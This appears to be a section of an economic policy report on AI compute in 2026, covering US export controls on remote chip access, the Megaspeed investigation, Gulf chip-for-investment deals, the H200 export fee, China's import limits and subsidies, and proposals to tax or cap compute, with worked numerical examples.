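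Existing loans are vulnerable in a different way, because repayment may depend on income from Chinese tenants. If a data centre's income is 1.4 times its loan payments and Chinese tenants supply a fifth of that income, losing them in February would reduce the ratio to 1.12. If they supply 30%, the remaining income would not cover the payments. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule's position on whether some earlier deals with Chinese tenants were legal at the time is open to dispute, so a lender may still be at risk even if its borrower stops serving those tenants now.

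Local investors can adapt by owning buildings instead of chips. Microsoft can lease a building from a Malaysian pension fund, install its own servers and probably still qualify for the exclusion, since eligibility depends on who receives and uses the chips. A local neocloud could also sell itself to an American parent. Either way, outside capital pays for data centres in Southeast Asia, but American companies control more of the compute in them.

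Suppliers and data centres must also investigate direct and indirect ownership by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. A small Chinese shareholding does not by itself make a company Chinese under the headquarters test, but they must still trace it through every fund and special-purpose vehicle. Tracing ownership could become more important from 10 January 2027. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postpones a separate 2025 rule that would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses in which they hold at least a 50% stake.

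### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that it is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to them. US officials also suspect that some of the chips were physically moved to China. Sending them there without a licence would have been a crime, but renting them out from Malaysia was generally outside export control, according to US government opinions from 2009 and 2014.

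Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and installs them in rented data centres, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (Chuah, 2026) cites reports of more than 200 shipments of restricted technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. The arrangement involves at least three parties besides Nvidia: a parent company in Singapore, an importer in Malaysia and a data centre landlord. A Chinese company could use the chips even if none of these parties were Chinese.

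In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export violations and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. That June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to crimes that "may have occurred".

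Singapore began an inquiry in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about server purchases. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. The government also barred her from returning to Singapore. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

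The large numbers in the press are allegations. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and a headline in The Information attributes more than $7 billion of chip sales to China to Alice Huang's ties to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. At $50,000 per installed chip, $12 billion would pay for about 240,000 chips, several hundred times the new threshold. If even a tenth of that capacity went to Chinese renters, the controls on shipment had stopped far less than regulators intended.

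Nvidia refused to sell during the investigation, before any court or agency had announced a finding. A neocloud can therefore lose its supply of chips because its only practical supplier has become nervous, and a lender has to allow for that as well as for a refused licence.

The case also shows how much the United States depends on other governments to enforce its chip rules. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026), the country's Ministry of Home Affairs states that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore can prosecute a company that lies on a customs form, but not one that truthfully declares a shipment the United States forbids. By November, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking for illegal re-exports and denied that it had cleared the firm.

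The Commerce Department had been working on the rule well before it appeared. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. House Democrats have asked whether officials halted or mishandled the Megaspeed inquiry, but neither has been proven.

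### Chips for investment in the Gulf

In the Gulf states, the United States used its power over licences to ask for money as well as security. Exporters had needed a licence since 2023 to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, partly because US officials worried about both countries' ties to China. In May 2025 President Trump visited the region and announced agreements that would let in many more chips.

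The UAE had already announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia announced $600 billion. G42, a technology company linked to the UAE state, would build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. In return, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

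Licences followed slowly and covered far fewer chips. Microsoft said it received one in September 2025 for the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42's limit was about a third of what the preliminary plan would have allowed it in one year.

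Deliveries were even smaller. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. Measured by TPP, that is fewer than 7,000 H100s, whereas the Abilene campus has about 100,000 newer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 10 July 2026 that the Commerce Department was easing export controls for the UAE. This removes some of the delay, but a buyer still needs Nvidia to deliver the chips, and needs insurers and lenders willing to accept a site in a region affected by the war in Iran.

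The promised money is even harder to count, because an announced total can include purchases of existing assets and investments that a state fund would have made anyway. In October 2025 a group that included MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, agreed to pay about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers, an American developer. That money goes to Aligned's previous owners, so the purchase adds computing capacity only if they reinvest the money in new sites or if Aligned builds faster under its new owners.

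### Whether licences attract capital or lose buyers

The case for this kind of bargaining is that a licence for scarce chips is valuable, as any scarce permit is. An investment condition lets the United States collect part of that value as money for its own data centres, while its officials get a say over security.

The cost of an investment condition to the buyer depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose a Gulf fund has to match $1 billion of chips with $1 billion of American investment for ten years, and that investment earns two percentage points a year less than the fund's best alternative. The fund loses $20 million a year, worth about $147 million today at a 6% discount rate, so the condition works like a tax of about 15% on the chips. If the fund would have bought the same American assets anyway, the condition costs it nothing and doesn't change where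 it invests.

Another reason to doubt the short-run benefit is that American data centres in 2026 were short of equipment and permits more than money. An extra $10 billion from Abu Dhabi might therefore mostly raise the price of sites that already have power. It would help more in a year when lenders had become cautious, as they did with CoreWeave.

The opposing argument is that buyers who need permission will look for a supplier that doesn't require it. Allied governments and the chip industry objected to the 2025 quotas on similar grounds, which is partly why the rule failed. A country that builds its data centres around another company's chips and software may not return to US suppliers when the controls loosen. China is the obvious alternative supplier, and its government has called the November rule "economic coercion".

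Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of chip supply, η. If the new licence requirement makes a Malaysian neocloud cancel an order for 10,000 chips, world production falls by η/(1 + η) of that order, assuming a demand elasticity of 1 as in the first example of the background section.

| Supply elasticity η | Chips that other buyers take | Chips that nobody makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8,300 | 1,700 |
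| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

When chip supply can hardly expand, as is nearly the case in 2026, Nvidia loses few sales and the licence mainly moves chips to other buyers, many of them American. The Malaysian neocloud's customers would also find it easier to rent from Microsoft's data centre nearby than to switch to Chinese hardware. So for the next year or two, the stronger case is that licences steer compute towards American companies. In five years, when factories have expanded and rival chips have improved, Nvidia is much more likely to lose the sale if an order is refused.

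How far the rules deter buyers also depends on how predictable they are. A strict rule that stayed the same for ten years might deter fewer buyers than a lenient one that could change suddenly. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes. But the day after the rule took effect, Trump said at the White House that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", and threatened companies with "tremendous penalties", according to EconoTimes. He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. A lender considering a ten-year loan to a site in Thailand has to decide which of these statements reflects US policy.

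A tax would be a poor substitute for the licence here because the government objects to particular users, and a tax would not keep out those willing to pay it. If the United States charged 10% on chips bound for Malaysia, a university in Kuala Lumpur might give up its cluster, while a well-funded Chinese AI company renting through Singapore would pay. But for buyers that officials would approve anyway, a known fee and an answer within 30 days could well cost less than waiting half a year for a free licence.

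## China: subsidised demand and restricted chips

Chinese technology companies have money for AI compute, and China adds power stations much faster than the United States does, but these companies cannot freely buy the best chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 the Chinese government also kept out many chips that US officials had approved.

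### Who pays for Chinese compute

Much of the money comes from large internet firms. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. That December the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned capital expenditure of 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026.

These plans are probably out of date. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, for over $35 billion at list prices. These orders may not all be delivered, and buyers often order more than they need when supply is short. Even so, orders of this size suggest that the firms are limited more by the supply of permitted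 chips than by money.

State funds mostly invest in making chips. The third round of China's national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) for chip factories and their suppliers. A separate national AI fund has about 60 billion yuan.

Cities subsidise compute users, often with vouchers that pay part of a company's bill at an approved data centre. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing offers 100 million yuan a year and covers up to 30% of a firm's computing costs, while Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan and covers up to 50%. At the 30% maximum, Beijing's budget would support 333 million yuan of spending, enough to rent about 2,000 H100s around the clock for a year at October's US price. The vouchers can help a start-up, but they are too small to affect the national price of compute.

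Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were also cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. The discount offsets those chips' higher electricity use but reduces the total cost only slightly. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, uses about 12 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving the price saves about 6 cents an hour, compared with a capital cost of more than $2 an hour in the CoreWeave examples.

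Estimates of installed capacity are rough. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops in mid-2025, equal to the rated speed of about 800,000 H100s. That total includes older chips, leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and gives little indication of how much capacity is in use. Chinese media reports from early 2025, cited by MIT Technology Review, claimed that up to 80% of newly built capacity was idle, partly because local governments and inexperienced investors had built data centres that AI developers did not want.

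### How the United States came to charge for chip sales

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier US export rules. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, then allowed them again after Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation putting the arrangement into law. The lack of a regulation made little difference, because Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

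On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% fee. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, later told lawmakers that Trump had started at 50%, that Huang had suggested 15%, and that Huang had accepted when Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

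A direct fee would have been legally difficult because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the law behind the export controls forbids charging companies for a licence application. The government therefore used two measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in force since 15 January 2026, moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. The government then imposed a 25% tariff on eligible chips entering the United States on their way to China.

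H200 chips bound for China have to go through the United States, although TSMC makes them in Taiwan and Nvidia would normally ship them directly to customers in Asia. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that only exports from the United States get the easier review, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they are exported.

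The January rule also limits quantity. Sellers must show that exports to China will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports. For any given chip, the total processing performance they ship to China may not exceed half of what they ship to US customers.

### From 3.4 million requests to $2.4 billion of sales

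In November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. The table combines them with later reports.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China | 3.4 million |
| Chips approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | more than 879,000 |
| H200s among the approved chips | nearly 580,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
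| H200 imports that Beijing might approve | fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion |

The first two figures, which come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), show that US officials had approved about a quarter of the chips requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Approval only permits a sale, however, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries read "Approved, not shipped".

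The stockpile and the sales figure are hard to reconcile. Dividing the $2.4 billion in sales by the 600,000 stockpiled chips gives $4,000 a chip, far below any plausible price. At the end of 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200, and at that price $2.4 billion buys about 90,000 chips. Earlier sales cannot explain the difference. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, and in late August Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China.

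Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than reported. The sales figure deserves more trust because Nvidia reported it to investors, while the stockpile figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The licensing rule remains in force.

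### Who bears a 25% fee

A fee normally reduces sales, but it may not if a government already limits how many chips can be sold. The fee can then come out of the difference between the most a buyer would pay for the last chip and the least the seller would accept.

Suppose Nvidia can earn $27,000 for an H200 elsewhere, only 100,000 H200s may enter China, and Chinese companies would buy all of them at $60,000 each. If Nvidia must give up a share of the price, it needs to charge more than $27,000 to keep that amount. The table assumes a demand elasticity of 1.

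| Fee, as share of price | Lowest price Nvidia would accept | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $27,000 | 100,000 |
| 15% | $31,800 | 100,000 |
| 25% | $36,000 | 100,000 |
| 50% | $54,000 | 100,000 |
| 60% | $67,500 | 89,000 |

In this example, the fee does not reduce sales until it passes 55%. Trump's opening demand was below that, so it would have moved money without changing the number of chips sold.

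Whether Nvidia or its customers bear the fee depends on the price Nvidia was charging before. If it was charging $60,000 a chip, it cannot raise the price without losing sales, so it bears the whole $15,000 fee. If it was charging $27,000 and now charges $36,000, its customers bear the whole $9,000.

The evidence is mixed on whether Nvidia or its customers would bear the fee. Nvidia's reported price of $27,000 was far below what H200s sold for on the mainland in 2026, so licensed customers could have paid the fee and still spent less than the mainland price. But Huang told lawmakers that "of course, we would like it to be lower", which suggests he expected Nvidia to bear at least part of it. A tariff may also cost less than 25% of the sale price, because customs officials charge it on the value declared at import.

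If the declared value equals the sale price, the government collected about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of sales. It would have collected about $3.9 billion if Nvidia had sold all 580,000 licensed H200s at $27,000. The revenue gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the leading Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the earlier H20 deal for this reason, arguing that the government should not risk national security to raise revenue.

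Trump said the sales would cut demand for Chinese chips and so help keep US firms ahead, the South China Morning Post reported. This is the administration's main defence of the sales, and it does not depend on the fee.

### Beijing's limits on imports

The Chinese government seems to accept the same reasoning but has drawn the opposite conclusion. It wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers, so it restricts purchases from Nvidia. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission for limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s to train models. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by early November.

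Chinese regulation therefore determines whether one more of the H200s in Hong Kong reaches the mainland. US officials have approved sales on about the same scale, and Chinese companies want the chips, but a company that offers 10% more still cannot bring one across the border without Beijing's permission.

An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile of 600,000 H200s would have added about 75% to the industry ministry's total for mid-2025. The chips would need somewhat less than one gigawatt of power, which is little for a country that added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. A change of policy in Beijing could probably add more compute within a few months than any new subsidy. At $27,000 each, the chips are worth about $16 billion, so at 7.5% interest each year of delay costs whoever is financing them $1.2 billion.

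Prices in the unofficial market show how much buyers want the chips. By the end of October, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. The comparable US server described in the background section cost $285,000. The asking price may exaggerate the shortage. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a university purchase that month at 437,350 yuan (about $67,000) per chip, or 3.5 million yuan for eight chips without the rest of the server.

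### The draft export controls of October 2026

China is also trying to keep its own technology at home. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of controlled exports. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of the 40 and would need a licence for the other 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft covers ways of designing AI chips from stacked or closely packed parts. China is particularly interested in this method because packing several weaker chips together can partly make up for the lack of the most advanced ones.

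The draft also covers technology for computing clusters. It would restrict companies that install certain Chinese AI models abroad, but not foreigners who use the models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These restrictions are still proposals, but a separate rule requiring companies to register exports in advance took effect the same day. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country.

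The controls would have little effect on the amount of compute inside China. They could matter more in places such as Malaysia, where a neocloud now needs a US licence to buy Nvidia chips. Switching to a Chinese supplier might not avoid the need for government approval, because the supplier might need a licence from Beijing to build the cluster.

### What a subsidy does when chips are scarce

Suppose a city has a fixed number of GPUs, all rented out at $2 an hour. The city then starts paying 30% of every customer's bill. Customers would now pay only $1.40 an hour and want more hours, but no more are available. They bid the rent up to about $2.86, where they again pay $2 themselves. The city pays the other 86 cents, all of which goes to the GPU owners.

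The next table repeats the calculation for different elasticities of supply, with a demand elasticity of 1.

| Supply elasticity η | Change in market price | Change in price customers pay | Change in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +43% | none | none |
| 0.2 | +35% | −6% | +6% |
| 1 | +20% | −16% | +20% |
| 3 | +9% | −23% | +31% |

If a city subsidises compute only for start-ups, they can outbid other users and get more of it, even though the total does not change. Subsidies can also increase the total in use when chips are idle. A voucher that start-ups can spend only at a half-empty local data centre may bring its chips into use with little effect on price. The idle clusters of early 2025 were therefore a better target for vouchers than scarce H200s, provided developers could run their software on the clusters.

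### When a compute subsidy is worth its cost

Qian and colleagues ask whether consumers gain more from a compute subsidy than the government spends. They analyse a theoretical market in which one company owns a large AI model and two competing firms adapt it with their own data, as two legal publishers might build rival assistants for lawyers. The owner first sets its prices for adapting and running the model. The two firms then choose how much data to use, and after that set their product prices.

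More data makes a firm's product better. Preparing V units of data costs the firm c_V × V², and the model's owner spends c_F × V² on computing. The government pays a share x of the computing cost, so the owner charges less for adapting the model, firms use more data, and consumers get better products.

Consumers always gain, but the gain exceeds the cost of the subsidy only if

c_F + 2c_V < ĉ

where ĉ is a threshold that depends on how strongly the two firms compete. Compute and data preparation must therefore both be fairly cheap. When they are expensive, firms add little data even with a subsidy, and the government spends more than consumers gain. One paragraph of policy advice in the paper gives this condition the wrong way round, but the formal result is clear.

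As the subsidy rate rises, the net benefit first grows, then shrinks and eventually becomes negative, because the government pays a larger share of a growing bill.

In the simplest version of the model, neither firm can take customers from the other, and the threshold is 1. The table uses this version with c_V = 0.3 and an unadapted model of zero quality. The sum is 0.8 when compute is cheap (c_F = 0.2) and 1.2 when it is expensive (c_F = 0.6).

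| Subsidy rate | Consumers' gain per $1 of subsidy, cheap compute | Consumers' gain per $1 of subsidy, expensive compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.15 | $0.68 |
| 50% | $1.03 | $0.57 |
| 60% | $0.97 | $0.51 |

With these invented values, Beijing's maximum subsidy rate of 30% would be worth its cost when compute is cheap, and Shenzhen's 50% barely would. Neither would be when compute is expensive. The test leaves out profits, so a government that also values its AI companies' profits would judge the subsidies more favourably. The model's owner always earns more with a subsidy, but the two firms that adapt the model earn less if compute is expensive enough.

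Qian and colleagues assume that the owner can obtain as much compute as it is willing to pay for, which does not fit a company waiting for an import permit. In the simple version of their model, if a chip shortage prevents the two firms from using more data, the quality and prices of the firms' products stay the same and the owner keeps the whole subsidy.

### Whether guaranteed demand can build a chip industry

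Supporters of China's approach can reply that supply will not stay fixed. High prices and import limits mean Chinese chipmakers can count on customers, state funds provide capital, and factories expand. In the subsidy table, China's supply elasticity would rise from near 0.2 towards 3, and the same money would buy more chips.

China's output of AI chips seems to be growing. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is more than Kessler's estimate, partly because US officials have an interest in showing that their controls work. The 2026 figure is also only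 a plan, which is weaker evidence than deliveries.

Even if Huawei met its target, the gain would be small compared with the supply of Nvidia chips that Beijing is keeping out. A 910C has roughly three-quarters of the H200's rated speed, so 600,000 of them would match about 450,000 H200s, fewer than are reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong. Nvidia's chips also come with software that most developers already use.

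Money alone cannot remove the main obstacles to faster growth in China's supply of AI chips. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they make the chips on older ones, which takes more steps and causes more defects. The United States has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. State capital can pay for more of the older machines and for a Chinese memory industry, but both take years. State funding is therefore more likely to speed up growth in the 2030s than in the next year or two.

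The effect of the subsidies also depends on which chips the subsidised customers buy. If they buy smuggled Nvidia servers, the higher price benefits smugglers rather than Huawei. The provinces' power discounts avoid this problem because only data centres with Chinese chips qualify.

Smugglers probably bring large numbers of AI chips into China, but nobody has a reliable count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Better records from sellers would improve the count. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) notes that Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation.

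Mainland prices suggest that smugglers' supply falls far short of demand. If H200 servers were easy to smuggle, competition would push their price down towards the foreign price plus the cost and risk of smuggling. An asking price three times the US cost means either that the risk is very high or that few sellers can get the chips. Raising the US fee would widen the gap between licensed and unlicensed costs and give buyers another reason to use smugglers. If Beijing let in the H200s now waiting in Hong Kong, smugglers would lose much of their market, and Huawei might lose much of its market too.

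## Proposals to tax, cap or license compute

The 25% fee on H200 sales and Beijing's import limits apply only to chips that cross a border. In 2026, US politicians and researchers also proposed taxes and limits on domestic compute. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the tax options by who would pay, including data-centre owners, chip importers, AI companies and employers. The main proposals in Congress differ widely in what they would charge for or limit.

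| Sponsor | What the proposal charges or limits | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | Electricity for data centres above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Ron Wyden | Data centres that mainly handle AI compute | A new excise tax, and no more tax incentives for construction |
| Mark Warner | Chips and other property in AI data centres | No immediate deduction of the full cost |
| Greg Casar | Tokens or AI revenue of large AI companies | 2% of the tokens' value or 3% of revenue, whichever is more |
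| Mark Kelly | "Computational processing" | A price per 10 kilobytes of data |
| Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | New data centres | A pause until national safeguards are in place |

Only the pause, which AP's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March, would limit quantity directly.

### Electricity, chips, data and tokens

Electricity is easy to tax because utilities already meter it. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. The tax would hardly affect the supply of compute. The Carnegie site uses about 2 kilowatts for each Blackwell chip, so the tax would add about 2 cents to the cost of an hour on a B200, which rented for $9.52 an hour in late November. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) discusses an earlier proposal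 for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would add about 10 cents.

Warner's bill would raise the cost of investing. US companies can now deduct the full cost of a chip from their taxable profit immediately, but Tax Foundation explains that the bill would end this for data centres with at least 20% AI use. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting a $50,000 chip immediately saves $10,500. Spread evenly over five years, the deduction would save the equivalent of about $9,050 today at a discount rate of 8%, so the chip would in effect cost 3% more. The change would affect profitable hyperscalers most. CoreWeave's interest costs exceed its operating income, so it has no taxable profit to reduce and would lose little at first.

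Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) reports that Wyden's tax, by contrast, would apply only to data centres whose workloads are primarily AI. A data centre where AI makes up 40% of the workload could therefore avoid Wyden's tax but not Warner's. To apply either tax, the tax authority would need to know what the chips were used for.

The amount of data is a poor measure of compute. Leahey (2026) points out that Kelly's bill taxes computational processing but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) performs about 800 trillion operations to process 750 tokens. A model a hundredth of that size would need about a hundredth as many operations for the same text, yet both would seem to owe the same tax under Kelly's definition.

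Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A tax on FLOP would reward companies for making their models more efficient, but officials would need the operator's records to count them. A tax on tokens could use the counts already on customers' bills, but Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position* that the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. They therefore propose a tax on the bill itself, such as 10%, with rates that could vary between model families.

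A percentage tax also works better than a fixed one when prices are falling. A fixed tax of 50 cents per million tokens would have been less than 1% of the price of GPT-4's output in early 2023. By early 2025, when output of the same quality cost under $1.50 per million tokens, the same tax would have been at least a third of the price.

### What the tax is for

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, share AI's costs and gains more evenly, and pay for oversight. A tax that serves one of these aims well may be a poor way to achieve another.

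Many economists prefer to raise revenue by taxing what consumers buy rather than business equipment. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings, compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Irwin and colleagues would likewise exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another.

With that exemption, a token tax would do almost nothing to slow automation. An employer that replaces its clerks with AI agents buys tokens as a business expense, so it would pay no tax on them. Slowing automation with a token tax would require taxing the business use that Korinek and Lockwood want to protect.

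In an article for The American Prospect, Casar argues that his proposed tax on AI tokens should both slow job losses and fund a jobs programme. The more the tax slows the spread of AI, the less money it will raise. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that Casar's rates of 2% and 3% would apply when unemployment is 5% or less and rise as unemployment increases. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so AI companies would owe more just as their sales weakened, and lenders would have to allow for that when deciding how much to lend.

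The environmental harm a data centre causes depends heavily on where it is and how it gets its power. A tax on emissions or a fee for water would track that harm better than a tax on chips. Bornstein and Bedi object to a flat electricity tax because a data centre running on clean power would pay as much as one that burns gas.

Total compute is an even rougher guide to danger. A weather service and a lab training a model that can break into computer networks might use the same number of chips. As a tax on compute rose, the weather service would probably give up its chips long before the lab was deterred.

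### The dispute over a compute tax

The entrepreneur and former presidential candidate Andrew Yang is the best-known supporter of a compute tax. Moneywise reports that he expects AI to "gut white-collar employment", and PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) says he wants the revenue to go directly to ordinary people. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson is more guarded, calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation, as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes new taxes on AI.

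Supporters can point to how little tax the industry pays. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that a company with many workers pays more tax than one that does the same business with machines. He would correct that imbalance before creating a new tax.

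The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) that because compute is an input to drug discovery, fraud detection and much else, taxing it makes all of those products more expensive. He adds that data centres are capital, so if investors can easily build elsewhere or not build at all, a tax on data centres leaves workers with less equipment, which lowers their productivity and wages.

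The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also expects builders to go abroad. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that the tax base is safe because labour's share of income, about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. This test is weak because if the share fell by one point a year for ten years, tax revenue might grow every year and still end up well below what the government needed. The past stability of labour's share is also weak evidence of how AI agents that can do office work will affect it.

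Albrecht is right that a compute tax could not replace income tax. Bandi estimates that the world's AI compute is worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, so a 10% tax on all of it would raise $43 billion to $130 billion. That is 2 to 5% of the $2.6 trillion that US individual income taxes raised in 2025 (Angelo 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*). The United States could tax only part of the world's compute, but even $4.3 billion, a tenth of the lower figure, would pay for a large oversight agency.

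His argument about wages is more persuasive for the 2030s than for 2026, because it assumes that the supply of capital responds strongly to a tax.

### Who pays while chips are scarce

Suppose every B200 is in use at a rent of $9.52 per GPU-hour, no more will arrive for a year, and the government taxes owners $1 per GPU-hour. The rent is already the highest at which all the chips are used. If owners raised it to cover the tax, some customers would leave and chips would sit idle. So the rent stays at $9.52, owners keep $8.52, and every chip stays in use.

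The tax affects supply when owners decide whether to buy more chips. In the earlier comparison, an owner with a 16% cost of capital needed at most $8.16 an hour, plus running costs, from a chip costing $100,000. An owner with an 8% cost of capital needed $6.84 from the same chip. A $2 tax would leave owners with $7.52, so a neocloud that borrows at high rates might stop ordering while a hyperscaler continued. The tax can therefore make the industry more concentrated.

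Existing lenders would much prefer a tax on chip purchases to a tax on chip use. If a borrower's income is 1.4 times its loan payments, a usage tax that takes 10% of that income cuts the ratio to 1.26. A purchase tax does not reduce the income from existing chips, and it makes those chips more valuable because fewer new ones will compete with them. However, it raises little money if companies stop buying chips.

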